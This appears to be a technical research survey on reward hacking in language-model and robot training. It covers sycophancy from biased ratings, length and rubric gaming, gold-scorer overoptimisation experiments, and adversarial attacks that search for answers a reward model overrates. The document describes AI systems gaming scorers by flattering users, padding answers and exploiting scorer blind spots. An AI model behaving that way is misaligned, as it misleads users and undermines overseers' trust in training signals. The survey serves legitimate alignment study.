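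Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it despite the problem. Its automated evaluations also generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable user results. This fits the explanation that biased labels cause gaming. Users' immediate approval can also differ from their later judgement. In its first statement, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

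The case is still weak evidence that biased ratings alone were enough. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that several changes may have contributed, including the use of fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of users. It did not report removing these changes one at a time. It also did not say whether it fitted a scorer to the ratings, and if it did, the scorer could have added its own errors.

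The relative weight of the signals also matters. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering one 0.5 points higher. With 20 per cent of the weight on user ratings, the frank answer leads by 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06. With 40 per cent, the flattering answer leads by 0.08, even though the ratings are no more biased than before.

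### Preferences for longer answers

Labellers may also reward length beyond its worth, and *A Long Way to Go* (2023) investigates the correlation between length and reward in language model training. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) group wordiness with sycophancy, as exploitation of surface features that go with high scores. Both labelling bias and fit error can lead to such exploitation. To tell them apart, researchers must compare how strongly the labels favour length with how strongly the scorer does.

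A scorer exaggerates labellers' preference for longer answers if it gives those answers a larger lead than the labels justify. If labellers choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60 per cent of the time, a perfectly fitted scorer gives it a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. That scorer ranks the longer answer first every time, so comparing how often labellers choose it with how often the scorer ranks it first would wrongly suggest exaggeration. A lead of 1.00 would correspond to labellers choosing the longer answer 73 per cent of the time, and 0.59 of that lead would be fit error.

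The answers in such a comparison must also be equally good in other respects, because a longer answer may deserve to win by covering more. And the comparison holds only for the lengths that labellers saw. If they compared answers of 100 and 200 words, their preference does not show how a scorer should rate an answer of 2,000 words. A scorer that kept adding points for every extra word could match the labellers perfectly on the shorter answers and still make a large fit error on much longer ones.

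### Rubrics that omit something and judges that misapply them

Researchers have to infer from human labels what the labellers wanted, whereas a rubric sets this out in advance as a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is the weighted share of criteria met. The judge serves as the scorer, even if it was not trained on labels for this task. If the label target is the score that a careful reader of the rubric would give, a judge that misapplies a criterion creates fit error, and a rubric that omits something important creates labelling bias.

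The same fault can count as labelling bias or fit error, depending on the target. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces CHERRL, a test environment that gives a judge known biases to study the gaming they trigger. Those biases are fit error when measured against the rubric, but they would be labelling bias if the target were the judge's own verdicts.

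In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed gaming when they trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on medical questions with rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to 1,000 separate questions using rubrics written by physicians. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and fell to about 28 per cent by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72 per cent. In a similar experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 per cent to about 46 per cent.

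The two judges applied the same criteria to the same answers, so an omission from the rubric cannot explain the gap between their scores. On 41.5 per cent of the medical criteria at step 600, GPT-4o-mini accepted the answer and the stronger judge rejected it. The reverse happened on 2.5 per cent. If the stronger judge was usually right, most of the gap arose because GPT-4o-mini misapplied the criteria, which is fit error.

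The fall in the stronger judge's score is harder to explain. The test rubrics shared no criteria with the training rubrics, so the answers may have become worse either because GPT-4o-mini misapplied the training criteria or because those criteria rewarded the wrong things. If the stronger judge had also graded answers to the training questions against the training rubrics, its scores would have helped separate these possibilities.

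Rubric Dropout, the team's remedy, ignores a random part of each rubric at every training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only some of the time. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent in science. The remedy could work whether the judge misapplied a criterion or the criterion was badly chosen, so its success does not identify the cause. The small improvement in medicine may also be chance, because almost every setting had only one training run.

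In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured misapplication and omission separately. They trained another open language model twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. To detect misapplication, they counted the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met but a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. To detect omission, they had strong judges use a seven-point scale, without the rubric, to compare answers from before and after training.

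| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality without the rubric, medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality without the rubric, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

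Quality still fell with the better judge, although it made fewer mistakes. In the medical experiment with GPT-OSS-120B, a panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when judging without it. Since the panel was the same both times, the rubric itself appears to have favoured worse answers. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

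The rubrics gave 90.2 per cent of their weight to including material such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6 per cent to being correct or leaving things out. A model could therefore gain more by adding material than by checking it. HealthBench, the collection of physician-written rubrics from which Yang and colleagues drew their medical test, has a milder imbalance of 76.1 to 22.5 per cent.

These results come close to a test of gaming with a perfect fit and suggest that an incomplete rubric can be enough to cause gaming. But GPT-OSS-120B still credited some criteria that the whole panel rejected. Language models also judged true quality in this experiment, and they may undervalue long answers. Mahmoud and colleagues say that they ran each setting only once and that their evidence for the effect of the rubrics' imbalance is correlational.

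### From possible causes to ordinary cases

The clearest demonstrations used unusually strong biases. Every Sudoku grid ending in 7 had a favourable label, and Williams and colleagues deliberately created gullible users. Evidence of bias in ordinary preference data is more mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three public datasets with a grader designed to account for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied between datasets. The differences were often largest where agreement was appropriate. Rewarding agreement with a user who is right is not labelling bias, so the general preference for agreement that Sharma and colleagues found may overstate the bias.

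A sycophantic assistant is not necessarily a product of gaming, because some sycophancy arises before any optimisation against a scorer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three open models at successive stages of training. Much of their sycophancy was already present after training on general text and example answers, and later training on preferences often made little or no difference. Sharma and colleagues likewise found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning, although they argue that a scorer that strongly penalised it would have trained it out.

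Biased labels can cause gaming by themselves, so a better network alone may not prevent it, but fit error still matters. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the rubrics were equally incomplete under both judges, yet switching to the more accurate judge reduced the loss of quality by 58 per cent in medicine and 81 per cent in science.

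## Gaming when every label is correct by construction

An experiment can remove labelling bias by using a gold scorer both to define true quality and to label the better output in each of many pairs. A second scorer learns from these labels, an optimiser raises the second scorer's ratings, and the gold scorer then rates the optimised outputs. Because the labels are unbiased, any gaming must come from error in fitting the second scorer to them.

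### A reward model in place of the labellers

Gao and colleagues introduced the design because human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed. Their gold scorer was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer with the higher gold score, so the labels contained no random errors. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained scorers with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model using best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning.

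One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the answers that a 12-million-parameter scorer rated highest among n samples.

| n | Selected answer | Score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado, full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
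| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that lets water into its cavity | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Between n = 10 and n = 100, the smaller scorer's score rose by 0.66 and the gold score fell by 0.82. The gold scorer ranks the sponge above the tornado, so the tornado won only because the smaller scorer had not learned to score answers as the gold scorer does. As the later rows show, results for a single question are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

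Pairwise labels are enough for best-of-n, because a scorer that reproduced the gold order exactly would always select the sample with the highest gold score, and so could not be gamed.

### How far quality rises before it falls

Gao and colleagues fitted a simple curve to the average gold score for each method of optimisation. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let R be the average gold score, measured so that the starting model scores 0 and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The curves are

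best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and b reflects how quickly the benefit wears off. Their values differ between the two methods and depend on the scorer.

For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/(2b), where R = a²/(4b). With invented values of a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2 (4 nats), which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 samples. Quality there is 0.8 standard deviations above the starting model's. It returns to its starting level at d = 4 (16 nats), which would take about 24 million samples per question. Best-of-n can therefore pass its peak early but need far more samples to lose all of its benefit.

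For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where R = b·d. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.4, the peak is at about 7.4 nats, where quality is 1.09 standard deviations above its starting level. Reducing b by a quarter, to 0.3, moves the peak to 28 nats and raises it to 1.59 standard deviations. A modest improvement in the scorer can therefore allow much more optimisation.

Gao and colleagues chose these curves because they fitted the data, without a theory that predicted them. The reinforcement learning curve is infinitely steep at d = 0, so they think it probably fails near there. But they chose the best-of-n curve using at most 1,000 samples per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. They found no satisfactory curve for the score itself, which kept rising roughly in proportion to d after quality began to fall.

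### Larger scorers and more labels

Larger scorers were harder to game. A single value of a could fit the reinforcement learning curves for every scorer size, while b fell smoothly as the scorer grew, so quality peaked later and higher. Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in b as a gain in robustness.

More labels also helped when the size of the scorer stayed the same. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size did little better than chance. To check whether they simply needed more training, the team compared three training runs:

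| Training data | Loss on held-out comparisons |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, used once | 0.686 |
| The same 2,000 comparisons, used four times | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, used once | 0.655 |

Guessing would give a loss of 0.693. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score after optimisation, but training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The small scorers trained on little data therefore lacked information about the gold standard that more training on the same labels could not supply.

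Gao and colleagues compared only two generator sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the larger generator did not make the gaming worse. It started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but quality peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between score and gold score was nearly the same.

The reinforcement learning curve also implies that fresh labels would help. Suppose a developer divides the optimisation into k equal rounds, each covering a distance of d/k, and trains a new scorer on the generator's current outputs before each one. This would add b·d·log k to the final quality. With a at 0.8 and b at 0.4, a single run to d = 7.4 would end with no gain, but two rounds over the same total distance would end about 2.0 standard deviations above the start. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment. Their calculation assumes that a and b stay the same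 in each round and that distances add up, and they expect it to fail if the rounds are too short. It also depends on correct labels, since biased labellers would approve the same bad outputs in every round.

### How much improvement the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their model treats the true quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given question makes a fraction p of these answers suitable. If a developer has M comparisons and allows at most K nats of divergence, the average gain in quality over the starting model satisfies

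gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K limits the average gain because the starting model picks answers independently of their quality. Its average gain is therefore zero, and very good answers are as rare among its picks as in the normal distribution. Shifting probability towards those rare answers increases the divergence from the starting model. An average gain of g requires a divergence of at least g²/(2σ²) nats, so a divergence of K nats allows an average gain of at most σ√(2K).

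M sets a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit a given question. The labels give no information about other answers, so their expected quality is average. Even a developer who knew the exact quality of every answer in the data could do no better than pick the best suitable one. The expected maximum of about 2pM normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

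Suppose σ is 1, p is 0.01 and M is 10,000. The data then contain at most about 200 suitable answers, so the gain cannot exceed 3.26. At a divergence of 5.3 nats the two limits are equal, so allowing more divergence does not raise the maximum. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 3.90. The bound also holds for noisy labels, and the paper proves that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same order.

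The team tested the rule with a gold scorer of 70 billion parameters and scorers of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For each scorer, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats. They then fitted several curves to these peaks, each with two adjustable constants. For the smallest scorer, trained without noise, the share of variation that each curve explained was:

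| Peak quality rises in proportion to | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The returns from more labels clearly diminish, but the exact rule is less certain. The difference in fit between the first two curves was not statistically significant for the smallest scorer, though √(log M) fit significantly better for the two larger ones. Larger datasets also covered more questions, because each question had 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset covered two questions and the largest covered 1,000, so some of the improvement may have come from the wider range of questions.

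Aouad and colleagues then added noise by drawing each label at random under the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6 per cent of the labels. The √(log M) curve still explained about 95 to 96 per cent of the variation in peak quality, although log M fitted slightly better for the smallest scorer. These errors were milder than one would expect from their number, because a label is most likely to flip when two answers have almost the same gold score. They were also random, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a consistent bias would do.

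### Why a low average error is not enough

The deposit case showed that a scorer can rank most pairs correctly and still be easy to game. A scorer with a low average error can also be easy to game. Suppose 99 per cent of a generator's answers have a true quality of at most 0.9, and the scorer rates them all correctly. The other 1 per cent are worthless, with a quality of 0, but the scorer rates them 1. Its mean squared error is only 0.01. But a batch of 500 answers has a 99.3 per cent chance of containing at least one worthless answer, and best-of-n then selects one.

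Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version of this result. They write ε² for the scorer's mean squared error on the starting model's answers. They also define a coverage coefficient C, which measures how far a better policy departs from the starting model. If the better policy always gives one particular answer, and the starting model gives it once in 400 attempts, C is 400. For any method of choosing answers with the scorer's help, there are cases in which the method falls short of the better policy by at least

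¼ · ε · √C

With ε at 0.1 and C at 400, the shortfall is at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof concerns the worst case, and trained scorers may do better. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that scorers with the same loss on held-out comparisons held up about equally well under best-of-1,000 sampling, whether that loss came from their size or their training data. A low average error may therefore help rank scorers trained in similar ways, but it cannot guarantee that any of them is safe to optimise.

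A guarantee also requires the labelled data to cover the outputs that optimisation favours. For optimisation with a KL penalty, *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that the loss is at most proportional to the variance of the scorer's error on the labelling distribution times a coverage ratio, which is the largest factor by which optimisation can make an output more common than it is in that distribution. If outputs can become up to 100 times more common, the guarantee is 100 times weaker than if none could.

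### Limited data without a fragile network

None of these results requires adversarial sensitivity. Limited data can explain much of what the gold-scorer experiments found, but it does not by itself produce gaming. In one proof, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal scorer that gives each answer its expected quality given the labels. An answer missing from the data gets an average rating. The average score of the selected answers then equals their average quality, however strong the optimisation, so the two level off together. Gaming begins when a scorer rates some answers more highly than the labels justify.

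A straight-line scorer can be gamed even when every label is correct. Suppose the true quality of an answer of w hundred words is w − w²/10, which peaks at 500 words. The labelled answers have 100, 200 and 300 words, with correct labels of 0.9, 1.6 and 2.1. The line that best fits them rises by 0.6 for every extra hundred words. It gives a 1,000-word answer a score of 6.3, although its true quality is 0. An optimiser that can lengthen answers will raise the score indefinitely, while quality falls after 500 words. This scorer has two parameters and no adversarial sensitivity, since adding one word changes the score by only 0.006.

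*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025) analyses a similar failure in a model where the generator and the scorer both use linear regression. The generator produces several numerical answers, and the scorer rates them more highly the closer they are to its own prediction. If that prediction is accurate enough, drawing more candidates steadily reduces the error. If it is too far off, the error falls at first and then rises. For example, if the correct answer is 0 and the generator's guesses vary around it with a standard deviation of 1, a single guess has an average squared error of 1. If the scorer predicts 2, the selected guess gets closer to 2 as the number of candidates grows, and the squared error approaches 4.

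Halder and Pehlevan set the scorer's mistake by hand, so their model does not show that a small dataset would produce it. It does show that a curve of falling quality is not evidence of a fragile network. Gao and colleagues got better results with extra labels, which suggests that missing information caused at least part of the gaming they observed. Neither gold-scorer experiment tested how the scorers responded to small edits, so adversarial sensitivity may also have contributed.

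### How a gold scorer differs from a person

The experiment counts the gold scorer's ratings as true quality even when they are wrong. In the riddle, the gold scorer rates the pothole answer at 0.55 and the sponge at 0.48, although most people would say the sponge is correct. Going from 10 samples to 30,000 therefore looks like an improvement. When a gold scorer and the scorer trained on its labels are both wrong about the same output, the experiment doesn't detect the gaming. Gao and colleagues built all their scorers on the GPT-3 architecture and warn that correlation between reward models could keep their results from transferring to human labels. Aouad and colleagues trained Qwen models on labels from a Llama-family gold scorer, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

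In extreme cases, it can be easy to agree with a gold scorer. In an example from *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), a heavily optimised language model was asked to name a company that gives back to the community. It named none and repeated phrases about ensuring compliance, trust and credibility. The learned scorer gave this answer 7.1, and the gold scorer gave it −0.9.

The amount of gaming also depends on which gold scorer and learned scorer researchers pair. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), researchers generally make the gold scorer much larger than the scorers that learn from it, because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold scorer had 2,000 times as many parameters as the smallest learned scorer but only twice as many as the largest. Nobody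 knows which of these ratios, if any, matches the difficulty of learning from people. Gold-scorer experiments therefore show that fit error alone can cause gaming, but they cannot measure how much of the gaming it causes in systems trained on human labels.

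## Whether optimisers exploit the adversarial sensitivity of scorers

People who call a neural network fragile usually mean that it is sensitive to small edits to its input. The gold-scorer experiments did not test scorers for this sensitivity, which researchers first studied in image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. A network may confidently classify an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon, even though the photograph still looks like a panda.

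*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015) attributed such errors to many tiny changes adding up. A simple classifier might multiply each number in an image by a weight and add the results. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, an attacker can move each number by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the total. Each change adds only 0.0001, but together they add about 15. If the directions were random, the changes would mostly cancel and typically shift the total by about 0.04. The harmful alteration is very unlikely to occur by chance but easy to find for anyone who knows the weights. Deep networks are more complicated, but the gradient still gives the most damaging direction for a small change.

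A scorer that is a neural network should be vulnerable to adversarial examples. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gave an early warning that if a neural network supplied the reward, adversarial examples could create "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no sensible goal. The post is best known for a boat-racing program that circled a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race, but the game's own points caused that failure, and no learned scorer was involved.

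Text is harder to attack than images because a pixel can be changed slightly but a word can't. An attacker has to add, remove or replace whole tokens (words or word fragments). Researchers disagree about whether adversarial examples come from features that really do predict the labels or from noisy labels. Whatever their source, adversarial examples can cause gaming only if an optimiser finds them.

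### How much harmless rewriting changes a score

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) measured sensitivity without searching for a scorer's weak points. It took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models in which one answer in each pair is better, and edited them in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some edits added typos or spaces around punctuation, some paraphrased the text, and others targeted code, mathematics or safety questions.

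The ten leading scorers they tested all became less accurate, and some did worse than chance on certain edits. Larger scorers suffered about as much as smaller ones. The team also trained a scorer of its own in the standard way, with these results:

| Type of question | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on edited pairs | Fall from paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 points |
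| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 points |

Some of these falls in accuracy reflect a spurious correlation rather than adversarial sensitivity. In the mathematics pairs, every good answer gave its result in one format and every bad answer used another, so a scorer could learn to tell them apart by format. Swapping the formats could reduce a scorer's accuracy from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent. The falls from adding spaces or typing errors are better examples of adversarial sensitivity. Paraphrases are the most realistic edits, but a language model wrote them, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand to see whether they kept the original meaning.

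A misranked pair is also weak evidence about whether an optimiser could exploit the scorer. An edit can reverse a ranking by lowering the good answer's score more than the bad one's, whereas an optimiser needs changes that raise a score. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used the same benchmark to compare training methods for scorers built on Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, but the benchmark measures changes in ranking, not how much an optimiser could raise a score.

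For very short answers, researchers can find the highest score by trying every possibility. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open scorers rate every token in their vocabularies as a complete answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Scorers trained for similar purposes often ranked different tokens best and worst, and they tended to overrate common tokens. One-word answers are probably rare in preference data, so these oddities may reflect gaps in that data more than sensitivity to small edits.

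### Searching for answers that a scorer overrates

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched for overrated answers directly. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. It needs two scorers, the target and a second one for comparison. If the target rates an answer above the ordinary model's average for that question, the attacker earns

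reward = target's score − λ · (second scorer's score)

and otherwise it earns much less. The team set λ between 8 and 12, so the attacker gained most from answers that the second scorer rated very low.

The first test used a gold scorer with 70 billion parameters and a target scorer with 8 billion. An attack counted as a strict success if the target rated the answer above average while the gold scorer rated it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Every attack on new questions succeeded.

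The team then attacked three leading open scorers and asked four people to judge 50 pairs of answers for each method. The judges disagreed with the ranking of Skywork's scorer (27 billion parameters) every time. They disagreed with Llama-Nemotron (70 billion) 83 per cent of the time and with Nemotron (340 billion) 79 per cent of the time. The Skywork scorer gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron to answers without punctuation.

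The image classifier that mistakes a panda for a gibbon is too sensitive to a trivial change, whereas a scorer that overlooks a passage of nonsense is not sensitive enough to a serious fault. If a scorer rewards answers that only repeat the question, its labelled data may have lacked that whole category of bad answer. All of these scorer weaknesses count as fit error if the original labellers would have rejected the answers, but only some involve adversarial sensitivity.

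In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) built attacks one token at a time with a method called REFORM. A language model proposes its most likely next tokens, and the search uses the scorer to choose among them. REFORM looks for bad answers that the scorer overrates by steering a model trained on reversed preferences towards high scores, and for good answers that the scorer underrates by steering a model trained on the real preferences towards low scores.

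An optimiser selects for answers that the scorer overrates, and underrated answers matter only because it misses them. REFORM clearly outperformed simpler methods at finding good answers that were underrated. But random edits and rewrites by a prompted language model were about as good as REFORM at finding bad answers that were overrated. This suggests that the errors most useful to an optimiser may not be hard to find. However, the scorers were weak even without edits, misranking 31 to 37 per cent of unedited test pairs.

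### What an ordinary optimiser can reach

How easily an optimiser comes across an overrated answer depends on how rare the answer is. Suppose it has probability q under the starting model. Best-of-n selection needs about 1/q samples to have a good chance of including it. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β can make rare answers common, but only if they score high enough. If all other answers have about the same score, the rare one comes to dominate at the optimum only when it leads them by more than

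β · log(1/q)

With β at 0.1, the requirements are:

| Probability of the answer | Samples needed for best-of-n | Lead needed for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 | 0.69 |
| 1 in a billion | About a billion | 2.07 |
| 1 in 10³⁰ | About 10³⁰ | 6.91 |

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning can both easily exploit a quirk that appears in one answer in a thousand. A particular string of ten tokens, each with one chance in a thousand, is far too rare for best-of-n to find. Reinforcement learning could in theory favour it, but under the Bradley-Terry model a score lead of 6.91 means that the scorer predicts labellers will prefer the string 999 times in 1,000. The training algorithm also learns only from answers it has sampled, so it would probably need a series of intermediate answers with gradually rising scores. But a scorer may overrate an enormous number of different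 strings, so the risk depends on their combined probability, which has to be measured.

An optimiser that follows the scorer's gradient through continuous inputs is not limited to what a generator produces. It does essentially the same calculation as an attack on an image classifier, so its ordinary use differs little from a deliberate attack. Designers who search this way without testing new candidates should therefore expect to encounter adversarial sensitivity. With text, the gradient can only indicate which tokens to replace, and the optimiser then has to try each replacement.

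Kwa and colleagues adapted a search method for token sequences to measure the tails of reward models' errors. If those tails were heavy, some answers would gain more in score than they lost to the KL penalty, however heavily the penalty was weighted, so the penalty could not prevent a model from exploiting them. The results for the scorers they tested were consistent with light tails, which counts against this extreme kind of exploitation. But no finite search can rule out a heavier tail further out, and other kinds of gaming are possible even with light tails.

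Bukharin and colleagues compared their attacker with a generator trained against the same scorers by standard reinforcement learning. They trained the generator for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. The table shows how often each method produced a pair that the target ranked wrongly or, where stated, a strict success.

| Target and judge | Ordinary optimisation | Trained attacker |
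|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter scorer, gold scorer as judge | 8% | 100% |
| The same, strict successes only | 1% | 100% |
| Skywork, human judges | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, human judges | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron, human judges | 18% | 79% |

Ordinary optimisation rarely reached the answers that the attacker found. In the gold-scorer experiment, ordinary optimisation often produced good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. The figures of around 20 per cent may overstate its success, because some disagreement between a scorer and its judges is normal. An older method that only swaps words for synonyms achieved 13 to 20 per cent on the same scorers. With 50 pairs per method, the standard errors were 5 or 6 points.

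The attacker also had a second scorer, which indicated where the target was likely to be wrong. When Bukharin and colleagues gave the two scorers equal weight in the attacker's reward, its strict success rate on the training questions fell from 93 to 16 per cent, so most of its success depended on the second scorer. An ordinary optimiser has only the target's score. Longer training might still lead it to stranger answers, since reinforcement learning can end in repetitive text that no labeller would approve, like the answer about compliance, trust and credibility.

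### Robots that open the wrong drawer

Robots are a useful test because many of their scorers take camera images as input, and adversarial examples are best known for images. But a robot can change the image only by moving itself or the objects around it, so it can't edit individual pixels.

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A learned scorer called Robometer estimated the probability of success from eight frames of each attempt. The simulator recorded which drawer had opened. For comparison, the team trained other robots directly on how far the middle drawer had opened.

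They optimised in two ways. The first adjusted all 252 million parameters of the network that generated the robot's movements. The second left the network unchanged and learned only which of 24 fixed sequences of random noise to feed into it. Each sequence tended to produce certain movements. The table gives the results for both methods, including one typical run of the second method, and shows how the fully trained robots did on a physical arm.

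| | Before training | Trained on Robometer | Trained on true completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full training, simulation** | | | |
| Opened the middle drawer | 17.2% | 27.4% | 31.1% |
| Opened only the wrong drawer | 14.1% | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| **Full training, physical robot** | | | |
| Opened the middle drawer | 10.8% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Opened only the wrong drawer | 8.3% | 24.2% | 10.0% |
| **Choice among 24 sequences, simulation** | | | |
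| Opened the middle drawer | 18.8% | 6.3% | 84.4% |
| Opened only the wrong drawer | 12.5% | 84.4% | 1.6% |

Under full training, both success and wrong-drawer failures rose. Whether this counts as gaming depends on how bad opening the wrong drawer is compared with opening none. Gaming is clear under the restricted method, because Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 while the success rate fell by two-thirds.

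The restricted optimiser could not construct unusual inputs. It could only make some of the robot's existing behaviours more common. With 24 equally likely options, its KL divergence from its starting distribution could not exceed log 24, or about 3.2 nats, which is roughly the same as for best-of-64 selection. Severe gaming can therefore occur without searching for adversarial examples, if the generator already produces a failure that the scorer overrates. Across two tasks and two scorers, only 11 of the 20 runs with this method made wrong-object failures more common.

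The robot could have learned new ways to fool Robometer during full training. To see how much of the rise required new behaviour, Luo and colleagues took 512 attempts recorded before training and weighted each by e^(S/β), where S is its score. The optimum of reinforcement learning uses the same factor. They chose β so that the weighted average score rose as much as it had in training. This predicted a rise of 7.2 points in wrong-drawer failures, compared with an actual rise of 10.2 across eight training runs, so most of the increase required no new behaviour. The remaining 3 points are poor evidence of new exploits, because the same method was wrong by more than 4 points for the robots trained on true completion.

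Robometer's error was also easy to understand, because it detected that the task was to open a drawer but not which drawer. Before training, it gave successful attempts an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, since most failures achieved very little. Optimisation could therefore raise the average score by replacing those failures with attempts that opened a drawer, whether or not it was the right one. When the team changed the instruction to name the top drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle drawer than to those that opened the top one. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, nearly all the scores fell sharply.

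The scorer made the same mistake with real video. In 120 attempts by the physical robot before training, wrong-drawer failures scored 0.59 on average and successes only 0.34. A weakness tied to the simulator's exact pixels would be unlikely to appear in footage from a real camera. Luo and colleagues also scored each simulated attempt on images with the other drawers returned to their original positions. Training on these scores largely removed the rise in wrong-drawer failures, but training on scores from images rendered again without moving the drawers back did not.

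Any labeller who checked which drawer had opened would reject these attempts, so the scorer's mistake is probably fit error. Luo and colleagues recommend training scorers on more examples of the right action applied to the wrong object, which suggests that the cause is a gap in the training data rather than adversarial sensitivity.

### What adversarial training reveals about the cause

Another way to look for the cause of gaming is to make the scorer more robust without changing its original labels. If gaming then begins later than before, fit error must have contributed to it.

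Bukharin and colleagues hardened scorers by adding about 1,000 pairs to the training data, in which an ordinary answer was marked as better than the attacker's. They trained a new scorer from scratch, attacked it, added more pairs and trained again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. With human preference data, generators trained against the hardened scorer stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps, according to language-model judges. In the gold-scorer experiment, peak quality was only slightly higher, but quality fell less as training continued.

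A sceptic could object that the labels did change. Each added pair marks one strange answer as worse than an ordinary one, so the scorer may have improved because it had more information. That would be a reason to collect more labels even if the network were not too sensitive to small changes.

But the extra information in the added pairs may not correct a bias. If the original labellers would also have rejected the strange answers, the pairs reduce fit error by bringing the scorer closer to the label target. They reduce labelling bias only if the original labellers would have approved of those answers. People rejected most of the attacks on the three large scorers, but they were not the people who had labelled those scorers' training data.

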